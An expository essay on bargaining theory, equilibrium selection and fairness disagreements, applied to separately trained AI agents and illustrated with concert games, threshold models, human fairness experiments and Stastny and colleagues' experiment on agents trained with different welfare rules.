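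The third requirement, which Stastny and colleagues call resource monotonicity, is that nobody should end up worse off because some outcome has improved. If Bea gets a better seat for Stravinsky in the two-concert example, her payoff there rises from 2 to 2.5. The Nash rule then recommends Bach only one time in six, and Bea's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both friends gain. The utilitarian rule also violates this requirement if Bea's payoff for Stravinsky rises to 3.5, because Stravinsky then has the higher total and she gets 3.5 instead of 4.

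Welfare functions can at least rule out some outcomes. In an extreme version of the game, one concert is worth 15 to Bea and 10 to Stan, and the other is worth 1 to Bea and 11 to Stan. An impartial judge would find the second concert just as good if the payoffs were swapped, giving Bea 11 and Stan 1. The first concert is better than that for both players, so Stan has no impartial argument for the second. The same test rules out neither concert in the asymmetric game, where the payoffs are 4, 1 and 2, 2. Swapping 4, 1 gives 1, 4, and 2, 2 is not better than that for both players, nor is 4, 1 better for both than 2, 2.

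So two careful designers could each choose a defensible rule and end up with agents that go to different concerts. Stastny and colleagues tested this case with a repeated version of the asymmetric game.

### What a conversation can settle

If Bea announces that she is going to Bach and Stan believes her, his best reply is to go too, since 1 is better than 0. Likewise, if Stan announces that he is going to Stravinsky and Bea believes him, her best reply is to follow him. If both make these announcements, they have to decide who will back down. When two drivers send conflicting messages, neither loses anything by backing down. Here, Bea would get 2 less by backing down than by getting her way, and Stan would get 1 less. Deciding who gives way is a bargaining problem with the same payoffs as the original game.

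Bea and Stan already know all the payoffs in this example, so neither can win the argument by revealing a fact. In *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?* (2026), two agents with private clues each choose a target. The paper proves that a particular equilibrium with pooled clues is better than a particular equilibrium without pooling, but that this improvement doesn't extend to every equilibrium. The agents therefore still need some way to end up in the right one.

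When people don't know each other's payoffs, they also can't easily tell from conversation whether a demand is sincere. If Stan says he will come only for Stravinsky, he may mean it, but he would have the same reason to say so even if he would settle for Bach.

*Playing cooperatively with possibly treacherous partner* also finds that communication leaves the Battle of the Sexes unresolved, and recommends a random device that decides whose preferred equilibrium the players use. That prevents a mismatch, but the players first have to agree on the odds, and in the asymmetric game the four rules disagree about those odds. Taking turns over many concerts raises the same question, because the friends have to decide how often to go to Bach.

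Talking can still help them. Bea might persuade Stan that a total of 5 matters more than equality, or they might both accept a rule that neither would have suggested. But one of them still has to accept less than they could have had under another defensible agreement, which the drivers never have to do.

### How learning selects an equilibrium

Groups often settle on one equilibrium without discussing it. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models how this can happen. Different people play a coordination game many times. Each knows only some of what others did in the past and chooses the best reply to that, though occasionally someone makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

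In a simplified version for the stag hunt, each hunter looks at ten past hunts, and stag is worth hunting only if the other player hunts it more than 75 per cent of the time. When everyone hunts stag, three mistaken hare hunts lower the share of stag hunts in the sample to 70 per cent, and a hunter who sees them will switch to hare. When everyone hunts hare, it takes eight mistaken stag hunts to make someone switch to stag. If one choice in a hundred is a mistake, the chance of three particular mistakes is about one in a million, and the chance of eight is about one in ten million billion. So over a long enough time, the group will almost always be hunting hare.

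The theory therefore predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action games, according to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008). Garrido-Merchán lists the same tendency among noisy independent learners as one of the places where game theory and reinforcement learning don't match neatly. But *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites work by Glenn Ellison showing that the wait for enough mistakes can be extremely long, so a group may stay in whichever equilibrium it started with. It also cites a result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that any stable state can be selected with suitable error rates.

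The division people settle on depends on what kind of mistakes they make. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, studied "intentional" mistakes, which are departures from the best reply that would benefit the person making them if enough others did the same. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, combined these with the logit rule, under which people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. They found that the egalitarian division then becomes the long-run norm. With logit mistakes that are not intentional, a different division emerges. Earlier models in which the rate of mistakes didn't depend on payoffs led to the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions.

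We can see this in the asymmetric game by imagining two large groups, one with Bea's payoffs and one with Stan's, whose members make mistakes only by holding out for the concert they prefer. Moving everyone from Bach to Stravinsky takes more than two thirds of the Stans holding out, and moving everyone back takes more than two thirds of the Beas. If all mistakes are equally likely, neither concert is more stable. But a Stan who holds out gives up the 1 he would get at Bach, while a Bea who holds out gives up the 2 she would get at Stravinsky. Under the logit rule, mistakes are more likely when people lose less by them, so the Stans hold out more often and the groups spend most of their time at Stravinsky, the egalitarian outcome.

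### Learners that test their beliefs

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) studies learners that are closer to artificial agents. Each player holds a belief about how the others play and acts on it for a while. From time to time it tests statistically whether the others' moves fit the belief, and draws a new belief at random if they don't. If the belief passes, the player still sometimes draws a new one, with a probability that falls as its expected payoff rises. This probability is ξ raised to the power f(u), where ξ is a small number, u is the player's expected payoff and f is an increasing function that determines how readily the player explores.

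Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches 0, the group spends almost all its time in approximate equilibria where the smallest f(u) among the players is as large as possible. This happens because the least satisfied player is the most likely to disturb an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, if f(u) = u, the smallest value is 4 for stag and 3 for hare, so these learners hunt stag. Young's process leads to hare because his players are equally likely to make mistakes however well they are doing.

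The same rule selects Stravinsky in the asymmetric game, where the worse-off player gets 2 at Stravinsky and 1 at Bach. But the result depends on how hard each player is to satisfy. Suppose Bea's f(u) is a quarter of her payoff, while Stan's is still equal to his. At Bach, both values are 1. At Stravinsky, Bea's is only 0.5, so she keeps disturbing that equilibrium, and the group ends up at Bach. If two companies could choose their agents' learning rules, each would therefore have a reason to make its agent hard to satisfy.

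Yang and Wu give an example with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Players who are equally ready to abandon a given payoff split their time between the two. If the second player uses u − 0.1 instead of u, then as ξ approaches zero the only long-run outcome is the one that player prefers. The bias is mild when ξ is 0.01, because the second player abandons its less preferred equilibrium with a probability of about 1.6 per cent per check, while the first abandons the other with a probability of 1 per cent. For the ratio of these probabilities to reach ten, ξ would have to be one in ten billion, and the group would then take a very long time to leave either equilibrium.

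*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the result to games with changing states and noisy observations, and applies it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Repeating the competitive one-season equilibrium is still an equilibrium of the repeated game. But if the firms are patient, remember enough past seasons and can observe each other's output accurately enough, suitable learning settings make every long-run outcome collusive. The least profitable firm then earns more than the least profitable firm would under competition. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to a monopoly's. A longer memory never lowers the smallest transformed value that learning selects.

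The two-firm market described earlier shows why memory matters. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm produces 1.71 and earns 8.82. If each cut its output to 1.5, both would earn 9, and the price would rise from 8.57 to 9. A firm that cheated could earn 9.19 for one season. If the other firm then returned to competitive output for two seasons, the cheating firm would lose 0.18 in each. That would deter a firm with a discount factor above about 0.63. To punish cheating this way, the firms have to remember the last two seasons.

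Collusion is a successful agreement for the firms, but the selection rule ignores buyers because they aren't among the learners. Wang and Wu's method also requires the firms to have information about the model and to start and stop their learning periods together. The number of situations to learn about grows quickly with memory. The theorem doesn't show that pricing programs in real markets will behave this way.

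All these results are about players who keep learning with one another until they settle, so they don't cover agents from different training runs that meet only once.

### Do agents really select equilibria?

In a footnote to their discussion of conflict, Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious to describe agents as "selecting" among equilibria, or to assume that one can always identify the right equilibrium. If Bea goes to Bach and Stan goes to Stravinsky, each is playing their part in a different equilibrium, but the outcome isn't an equilibrium and nobody selected it. Learners may also cycle without ever settling on an outcome.

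*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* lists as separate problems whether players will reach an equilibrium and which one they will reach. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), a study of language-model agents, first checks whether the agents' combined choice is a Nash equilibrium and, if it is, classifies the equilibrium, for example as a "green transition" or a "tragedy of the commons". An agent that ignores its payoffs needs a different remedy from one that understands them but always steers towards the same equilibrium.

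Hammond and colleagues reply that their argument needs only several workable outcomes that are incompatible with one another. That seems right for Bea and Stan. Equilibrium explains why neither would back out of a concert once both were going, but their disagreement over which concert to attend doesn't depend on it. The objection is a bigger problem for the results about learning, which assume that players choose nearly the best reply to their beliefs. But even if Stan always goes to Stravinsky out of habit, Bea still has to predict where he will be.

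## How do beliefs about what others will accept decide whether a deal is reached?

Bea only has to guess which of two concerts Stan will go to. In most bargaining, she would have to guess his acceptance threshold, the smallest share he will take rather than let the deal fail. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote of "pure bargaining", in which "each party is guided mainly by his expectations of what the other will accept". Hammond and colleagues make a very similar claim about artificial agents.

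### A demand and a threshold

A small model shows how such expectations matter. An agent and a co-player can share a sum of 1 if they agree how to divide it. The agent demands a share x, which leaves 1 − x. The co-player accepts if 1 − x is at least its threshold t, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent doesn't know t, so it chooses the x with the highest value of

x × (the probability, as the agent believes it, that t is at most 1 − x)

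A bigger demand earns more if the co-player accepts it, but the co-player is less likely to accept.

Suppose the agent trains with co-players whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. All of them accept 0.2, so a demand of 0.8 always succeeds. If the agent demands 0.9, half of them refuse and its average payoff drops to 0.45. The agent therefore learns to demand 0.8. It then meets co-players with thresholds spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5. They always refuse its demand, although all of them would have accepted an equal split.

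The table gives the agent's average payoff for several demands. In the last column, it is equally likely to meet either group.

| Demand | Thresholds 0 to 0.2 | Thresholds 0.2 to 0.5 | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.325 | 0.488 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.400 |

An agent that trains on the even mix learns to demand 0.55. The tougher group accepts this demand five times in six, so the agent earns about 0.46 from it instead of nothing.

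### Is the agent overconfident?

Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent could become catastrophically overconfident if the agents it trained with were too similar. The agent that demands 0.8 is overconfident in this way, because it acts as if it were certain to succeed when it is certain to fail. The model is only arithmetic, but it helps show when the warning should apply.

The harm from narrow training depends on which kind of co-player was missing. An agent that trained only with the tougher group learns to demand 0.5. When it meets the softer group, it gets 0.5 instead of the 0.8 it could have had, but every deal goes through and its co-players receive the other half. Narrow training leads to impasse when the training partners were softer than the later ones.

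High stakes make the error worse. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 if a deal fails, as when a strike stops production. The agent with mixed training then does best to lower its demand from 0.55 to 0.5, which nobody refuses. The agent that trained only with the soft group has never seen anybody refuse 0.8, so it gives failure a probability of zero and would keep demanding 0.8 even if failure meant losing 100.

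The example is also extreme, because the two ranges of thresholds don't overlap. If the tougher group's thresholds ran from 0.1 to 0.5, a quarter of them would accept the demand of 0.8, and the agent would average 0.2. An agent that could learn during the negotiation and try again with the same co-player might lower its demand after a refusal or two.

Even an agent with accurate beliefs sometimes fails to reach a deal. The agent with mixed training demands 0.55, although it correctly expects one in six of the tougher co-players to refuse. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best demand would be 0.5, and half of all negotiations would fail despite the agent's exactly correct beliefs. Hammond and colleagues describe this trade-off between demanding more and risking refusal, and add that general advances in AI may not remove it, because it comes from the agents' incentives rather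 than a lack of ability. More varied training co-players can correct a mistaken belief about thresholds, but the agent still won't know the threshold of the particular co-player it faces.

### Thresholds that respond to the agent

So far, the co-players' thresholds were fixed. Suppose the agent retrains with the tougher group and now demands 0.5 from everybody. If those co-players all raise their thresholds by 0.1, to between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent retrains again, its best demand falls to 0.4 and each co-player gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. Co-players who expect the agent to accommodate them gain by asking for more, and the agent is right to expect tougher co-players. This can continue until the co-players leave the agent only the minimum it will accept. If that minimum is 0.4, any further increase in their thresholds causes impasses.

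Human negotiation can work in a similar way. In Cross's *Negotiation as a Learning Process*, negotiators plan their demands around what they think the opponent is doing. When events prove them wrong, they revise their expectations and then their demands.

The lowest offer a co-player will accept can also fall. If the agent offers 0.2, the co-player gets 0.2 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A naive learner, which treats the agent's demands as fixed, will therefore learn to accept almost anything. Refusing helps only if it leads the agent to offer more next time. A co-player therefore has a reason to refuse only if it takes the agent's learning into account, as opponent-shaping methods do.

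Expectations about the next offer can matter as much as expectations about the other player. *Lecture 12* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, sets out a model by Joel Sobel and Ichiro Takahashi in which a seller offers a good that is worth nothing to her. Only the buyer knows what it is worth to him, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller can name just one price, she does best with 0.5 and sells half the time. If she can name a new price after every refusal, the buyer has a reason to wait. When each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 per cent, she opens at about 0.09, and only a buyer who values the good at more than about 0.91 accepts at once. A buyer who values it at 0.8 refuses to pay 0.09 because he correctly expects a lower price next round.

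The faster the offers follow one another, the less is lost by waiting a round, and the lower the seller's opening price. Software agents can exchange offers very quickly, so a patient buyer's agent might gain a lot from this. But the result holds for one type of equilibrium, and the model has others in which the seller keeps her price high because she and the buyer both expect that cutting it too fast even once would make it collapse.

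### When both sides make demands

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed two ways to predict the outcome of a bargain. One starts from properties that a solution ought to have and leads to the Nash rule for dividing gains. The other treats the negotiation itself as a game. In the version that economists now call the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a sum of 1 without seeing the other's choice. If the shares add up to 1 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. A player's demand is therefore also the least they will accept, since they get either that share or nothing.

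Every exact division of the sum is an equilibrium. If one player demands 0.9, the other does best by demanding 0.1. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand everything, because neither can gain by lowering their demand alone.

The outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. If each expects the other to demand 0.4, both demand 0.6 and both get nothing. If each expects the other to demand 0.6, both demand 0.4 and leave 0.2 unclaimed. In both cases, each player responds correctly to a mistaken belief about the other.

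Nash narrowed down the equilibria in 1953 by assuming that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Duman and Trockel call this step the smoothing of the game and trace a line of research to Nash's paper. Let h be the probability that the two demands are compatible, and suppose it falls smoothly as their total rises. A player who demands slightly more gains in proportion to h, but loses their whole share if the increase makes the demands incompatible. The gain and loss balance at only one share. Both players face the same h, so they must demand the same share in any equilibrium where a deal is possible. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach a half.

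*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) derives an equal split from a similar idea. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of a breakdown. The more risk-averse player gets less. These models explain fair division as a result of caution, and they assume that both players have the same view of the risk. An agent that underestimates the risk asks for more than half, as did the agent that trained with soft co-players, which saw no risk in demanding 0.8.

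### Commitments that collide

A player can try to win a negotiation by making it too costly to back down. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so he won't pay it. If the seller knows this and would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, she has to accept his price.

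But the seller could make a bet too. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post and consider a signed offer absolutely binding. If each signs a letter before the other's arrives, "both are bound to incompatible positions" and neither can respond to the other's offer. There is no sale, even though both know every relevant fact about the house.

Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) uses a slightly simpler version. Two players each demand a share of a sum of 1. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns their cost of backing down. With probability q the cost exceeds the whole sum, so the player will not back down. Otherwise it is zero. Both then decide whether to hold out or concede. If only one concedes, that player gets the share the other's demand left them. If both concede, each gets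 that share plus half of whatever remains. If both hold out, they get nothing.

Suppose q is 0.3 and both players plan to demand half, but one considers demanding 0.73 instead. The table shows what this player would get, assuming anyone who can back down does. The last column gives the same player's payoffs if both demand 0.65.

| Who can back down | Probability | Demands of 0.73 and 0.5 | Both demand 0.65 |
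|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 0.49 | 0.615 | 0.50 |
| Only the other player | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Only this player | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Neither player | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.455 |

Demanding 0.73 earns 0.56 on average, which is better than a guaranteed half. The other player can reason in the same way, so a plan to split the sum equally isn't stable. Both players demanding 0.65 is an equilibrium. The deal then fails 9 per cent of the time, and each player averages 0.455, less than if both had asked for half.

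Dutta proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the deal fails with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Weak commitments are more tempting to try because the other player will probably be able to back down. Neither player is mistaken in this model. Both know q and accept a small risk of impasse for the chance of a larger share.

The result depends on the details of the model. In another version, the cost of backing down can take any value, and both players learn the costs almost exactly before they decide. A greedier demand then leaves the other player less to gain by conceding, so the other holds out more often. Dutta finds that this rules out impasse if both players face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle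 Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, he finds that "familiar" bargainers agree immediately. By "familiar" he means that the two never stay with a plan that both would rather renegotiate. He assumes this behavior and does not show that people who know each other well behave this way, but strangers would have less reason to count on it.

Schelling also noted that people can commit themselves by sending an agent with instructions that are difficult or impossible to change. A company does this when it gives its purchasing agent a fixed price limit and leaves nobody on call to change it. If its supplier does the same, the two agents can fail to agree on a sale that both companies want. Hammond and colleagues point out that such a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives companies a reason to remove the person who could have saved the deal.

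### Private information

Two players can also fail to reach a deal when neither has made a commitment, if each knows something the other doesn't. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

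Suppose a used car could be worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to its seller and to a buyer, with all values equally likely. They agree to write down their values and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade at the midpoint. The car is worth $4,000 to the seller. If she writes $4,000 and the buyer is honest, her average gain is $900. If she writes $6,000, she loses some sales but gets a better price on the rest, and her average gain is $1,200. So she has a reason to overstate her value, and the buyer has a similar reason to understate his.

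Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had worked out an equilibrium for this game. The seller asks for two thirds of her value plus $2,500, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus about $833. If the car is worth $4,000 to her and $6,000 to him, she asks for $5,167 and he offers $4,833. They don't trade, although any price between $4,000 and $6,000 would make both better off. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the car is worth at least $2,500 more to the buyer than to the seller.

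Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other set of rules does better in this example. More generally, if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible, no form of bargaining produces every worthwhile trade, as long as both people are free to walk away and no outsider pays them to take part. To make every worthwhile trade happen in the car example, an outsider would have to contribute at least $1,667, which is as much as the trade is worth to the two people on average.

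Only 56 per cent of the worthwhile trades take place in the Chatterjee-Samuelson equilibrium, but they include the most valuable ones, so the buyer and seller still get 84 per cent of the possible gains. A fixed price of $5,000, which either of them could refuse, would give them 75 per cent. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can limit the loss to half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

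The theorem does not apply to every deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a case where the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, all equally likely. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens. The theorem also does not apply if everyone knows that the buyer values the object more. If a car is worth at most $5,000 to any seller and at least $6,000 to any buyer, a price of $5,500 always works. The buyer and seller could still fail to agree, because $5,100 and $5,900 would also work, but the cause would not be uncertainty about whether to trade.

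Evidence from real negotiations partly supports the theory. Wolitzky reports that strikes over union contracts seem to be more frequent and longer when there is more uncertainty about private information. But real bargainers compromise, for example by splitting the difference, more often than the models predict. In laboratory experiments, private information changes behaviour considerably, though not clearly in the way the equilibria require.

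### What people regard as fair

People also turn down deals when they have made no commitment and know all the relevant facts. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second person accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, neither gets anything. Henrich (2000) explains that with $20 to divide in whole dollars, two purely selfish players would agree on $1 for the second person. In industrial societies the most common offer is half, the average is between 40 and 50 per cent, and people often refuse low offers.

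*In search of homo economicus* (Camerer, Fehr and colleagues, 2001) tested whether this is true everywhere. Twelve field researchers ran ultimatum games and two related games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers and slash-and-burn farmers, in 12 countries. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent, and both the Aché and the Lamelara offered more than half on average. University students in earlier studies differed much less from country to country.

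An article on the website Evonomics suggests why some of these groups made low offers and rarely refused them. Social life in small-scale societies depends on kinship, reciprocity and status, which have little to do with a one-off exchange of cash with a stranger. People can benefit their family by taking the money, and they see no principle that would justify refusing it.

In the model's terms, each society has its own range of thresholds. Somebody who learned to bargain where people accept a quarter might do badly among people who expect half. The experiments don't test this directly, since the players in each game came from the same society. A generous offer is also ambiguous evidence about beliefs, because some people make one for fear of a refusal and others because they think it's right. The dictator game, also in the study, helps to separate these motives because the second person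 can't refuse.

Most disputes have no obvious fair answer like the equal split in the ultimatum game, and people tend to prefer the answer that suits them. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues demonstrated this in a 1995 experiment based on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants played the two sides and tried to settle, with legal costs that rose as they talked. If they failed, a judge's award decided the case. Before negotiating, each participant guessed what the judge would award and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

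All the participants read the same case file, but some learned which side they would play before reading it and others learned afterwards. Among those who knew beforehand, the plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,600 more than the defendants did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their side afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Nobody had private facts about the case, so the difference came from how the participants interpreted the same evidence. In a later experiment by the same group, 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle when they received no special instructions, compared with 4 per cent when each person first listed the weaknesses of their own case.

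These experiments show that the settlement a person will accept can depend on which side they are on. They don't fully separate fairness from prediction, because a plaintiff who expects a large award has a practical reason to refuse a small settlement. An artificial agent trained only as a seller might learn an equally one-sided idea of a reasonable price, but experiments with people can't establish that.

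In 1982, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan studied bargaining in which two ideas of fairness conflict. Pairs of people exchanged messages by computer to divide 100 lottery tickets, and both got nothing if they didn't agree before a deadline. Each ticket gave its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. One idea of fairness is to split the tickets equally, which gives the first player an average of $10 and the second $2.50. The other is to equalise average winnings at $4 each, by giving 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize.

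Roth and Murnighan varied who knew the prizes. When the player with the smaller prize knew only their own prize, the pairs mostly agreed on equal numbers of lottery tickets. When this player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two divisions, 50–50 and 80–20 in that player's favour. Pairs more often failed to agree when it wasn't common knowledge who had been told what. A player with a $20 prize who doesn't know that the other player has seen both prizes may think a demand for 80 tickets is greedy, while the other player thinks it is reasonable.

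### Why agents can't just say what they will accept

An agent that needs to know a co-player's threshold could ask, which is easy for language-model agents. A truthful answer is enough when the thresholds are compatible and the only problem is a mistaken belief. For example, if the agent that demands 0.8 hears from an honest co-player that the co-player will accept no less than 0.4, the agent can ask for 0.6 and both gain.

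But the co-player in this example has an incentive to exaggerate. If it expects the agent to believe whatever it says, it gains by claiming a threshold of 0.6. The agent will partly discount even an honest statement if it allows for exaggeration. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to every kind of conversation because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, however many rounds of talk it includes, there is an equivalent procedure in which both players confidentially report their true values to a go-between, who then does what they would have done in the original game. No such procedure achieves every worthwhile trade in the car example, so no conversation does either.

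Proof is more useful than a statement in a negotiation. Schelling remarked that it is easier to prove something true than something false, since an honest negotiator can produce a doctor's report or audited accounts. This works for facts such as costs, but no document can prove how stubborn a negotiator intends to be. Where players can commit themselves, saying "I will take no less than 0.6" is itself a move, and the first to say it convincingly wins. If two agents both announce their limits as early as possible, each may commit before hearing the other's limit, and they will reach no deal if the limits are incompatible.

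Honesty also doesn't help if the thresholds are incompatible. If one agent sincerely believes its fair share is 0.6 and the other believes its own is 0.5, they only learn from exchanging these numbers that no deal is possible until one of them gives way. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, the player with the smaller prize needed to know the other prize to see that equal numbers of tickets meant unequal amounts of money. This information was accurate, but it gave the pair a second fair division to argue about.

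## What happens when separately trained agents follow different rules of fairness?

Two companies can set up a dispute like the one over lottery tickets before their agents meet, if one trains its agent to aim for the highest total payoff, the other trains its agent to aim for equal payoffs, and neither knows what the other has chosen. Stastny and colleagues studied this situation in 2021, in an early experiment with small reinforcement learners.

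Stastny and colleagues call the people or companies that the agents act for "principals". The principals train their agents separately and deploy them without having agreed on anything. If the principals have trained the agents on incompatible welfare functions, the researchers call the result normative disagreement. In an earlier draft of the study, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare such an agent to Schelling's negotiator, whose instructions nobody can change. A trained policy's parameters likewise fix how it weighs its principal's interests against the co-player's, even if nobody chose that trade-off.

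### Four games

The experiment uses four repeated games, which differ in whether a player can gain by defecting and whether the players disagree about the best agreement.

| Game | Can a player gain by defecting? | Do the players disagree about the best agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
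| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, Bea and Stan each choose a concert in every round. Neither can gain by going to a different concert from the other, so the temptation to cheat can't explain a failure to meet.

The asymmetric Coin Game adds that temptation. Two coins appear on a grid at once. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. The Disagreement coin is red or blue, and only the player of that colour can collect it. The total payoff is highest if both players always go for the Cooperation coin. Under a rule based on both total payoff and equality, the player who gains less could sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

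### Two learning algorithms

One of the algorithms, LOLA, predicts its co-player's next learning step and contains no explicit concept of fairness. The other, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, 2017), adapts tit-for-tat to games with many states, where copying the other player's last move often makes no sense.

During training, the agent learns a cooperative policy for both players, which maximizes a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy. During play, it follows the cooperative policy and watches for defection. At each step it calculates

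co-player's gain = (co-player's reward from its actual move) − (its reward if it had made the cooperative move)

and when it concludes from these gains that the co-player is defecting, it switches to the punishment policy for a while. Lerer and Peysakhovich's version maximized the players' total payoff and punished by playing selfishly. Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any welfare function, and their agents punish by making the co-player's reward as low as possible.

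Some agents were trained with the utilitarian rule and others with an inequality-averse rule, which is the total payoff minus β times the gap between the players' recent rewards. In the concert game, ignoring the averaging over recent rounds, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4 under the inequality-averse rule, so an agent with β above one third prefers Stravinsky. According to the draft, these two rules were chosen largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximize them directly. The experiment does not test the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rules as training goals.

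### Scoring an outcome without choosing a rule

To compare the four games, Stastny and colleagues needed a measure of cooperation that did not favour one idea of fairness. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculate

(w of the actual outcome − w of failure) ÷ (w of the best possible outcome − w of failure)

and the normalized score is the highest of these numbers. In the concert game, failure means that the friends never meet. Always going to Bach scores 1 because it is the best outcome under the utilitarian rule, and always going to Stravinsky scores 1 because it is the best under the inequality-averse rule.

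Taking turns gives Bea an average of 3 and Stan 1.5. The Nash rule would choose this outcome, but taking turns scores only 0.9 under the utilitarian rule and less than 1 under the other. The measure is therefore neutral only between the rules on the list.

### Results in the concert game

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

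The draft gives figures for tit-for-tat agents in the concert game, averaged over 40 training runs. Bea's average payoff per round comes first.

| Bea's agent | Stan's agent | Same training run | Separate training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Inequality-averse | Inequality-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Utilitarian | Inequality-averse | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

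Agents with different fairness rules got nothing, because for 100 rounds one went to Bach and the other to Stravinsky. The same happened when Bea's agent was inequality-averse and Stan's was utilitarian, even though each then went to the other's favourite concert.

The small loss between agents with the same rule may understate the problem that real companies would have. In the published study, utilitarian training sometimes produced agents that went to Stravinsky, and Stastny and colleagues discarded these agents. Two companies could agree on a rule and still deploy incompatible agents if they didn't check for this.

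LOLA agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners, and 1.30 and 0.70 with agents from other runs. A shared Bach concert is worth 4 and 1, and a shared Stravinsky concert is worth 2 and 2, so we can calculate from these averages how often the agents met.

| LOLA agents | Both at Bach | Both at Stravinsky | Different concerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training run | 45% | 45% | 10% |
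| Separate training runs | 20% | 25% | 55% |

Two agents that each tossed their own coin would have gone to different concerts only half the time. When paired with an agent it hadn't trained with, a LOLA agent did slightly worse than if it had learned nothing.

LOLA runs mostly ended with both agents always at Bach, both always at Stravinsky, or both alternating. These are the best outcomes under the utilitarian, inequality-averse and Nash rules, and Stastny and colleagues classify LOLA agents by the rule that fits their behaviour. But nobody gave LOLA a rule, and they note that it would also fail in the symmetric version of the game, where all impartial rules recommend the same fair coin flip. LOLA's failure is therefore closer to the Hanabi agents' incompatible codes than to a dispute about fairness. The tit-for-tat agents did have different rules, which the experimenters had assigned them.

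### Who holds which rule

In the asymmetric Coin Game, pairs of separately trained tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 if both were utilitarian and 0.95 if both were inequality-averse. When the rules differed, pairs scored 0.12 if the first player was utilitarian and the second inequality-averse, and 0.92 the other way round.

The rules of the game may explain this. Suppose the first player gains more from Cooperation coins than its co-player does. If the first player is utilitarian, it expects its co-player to join it at every Cooperation coin, but an inequality-averse co-player sometimes takes a Disagreement coin to even out their payoffs. If the fairness rules are swapped, the first player would tolerate its co-player taking extra coins, but the utilitarian co-player doesn't try to. Each is then willing to concede more than the other asks for, so they cooperate.

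If this explanation is right, different ideas of fairness do the most harm when each player holds the one that favours it. The average of the two cases, 0.12 and 0.92, is 0.52, but that may be too optimistic for agents that companies build for themselves. In the motorcycle experiment, people who knew which side they were on expected a judgment that favoured that side, and companies may drift towards self-serving rules in the same way.

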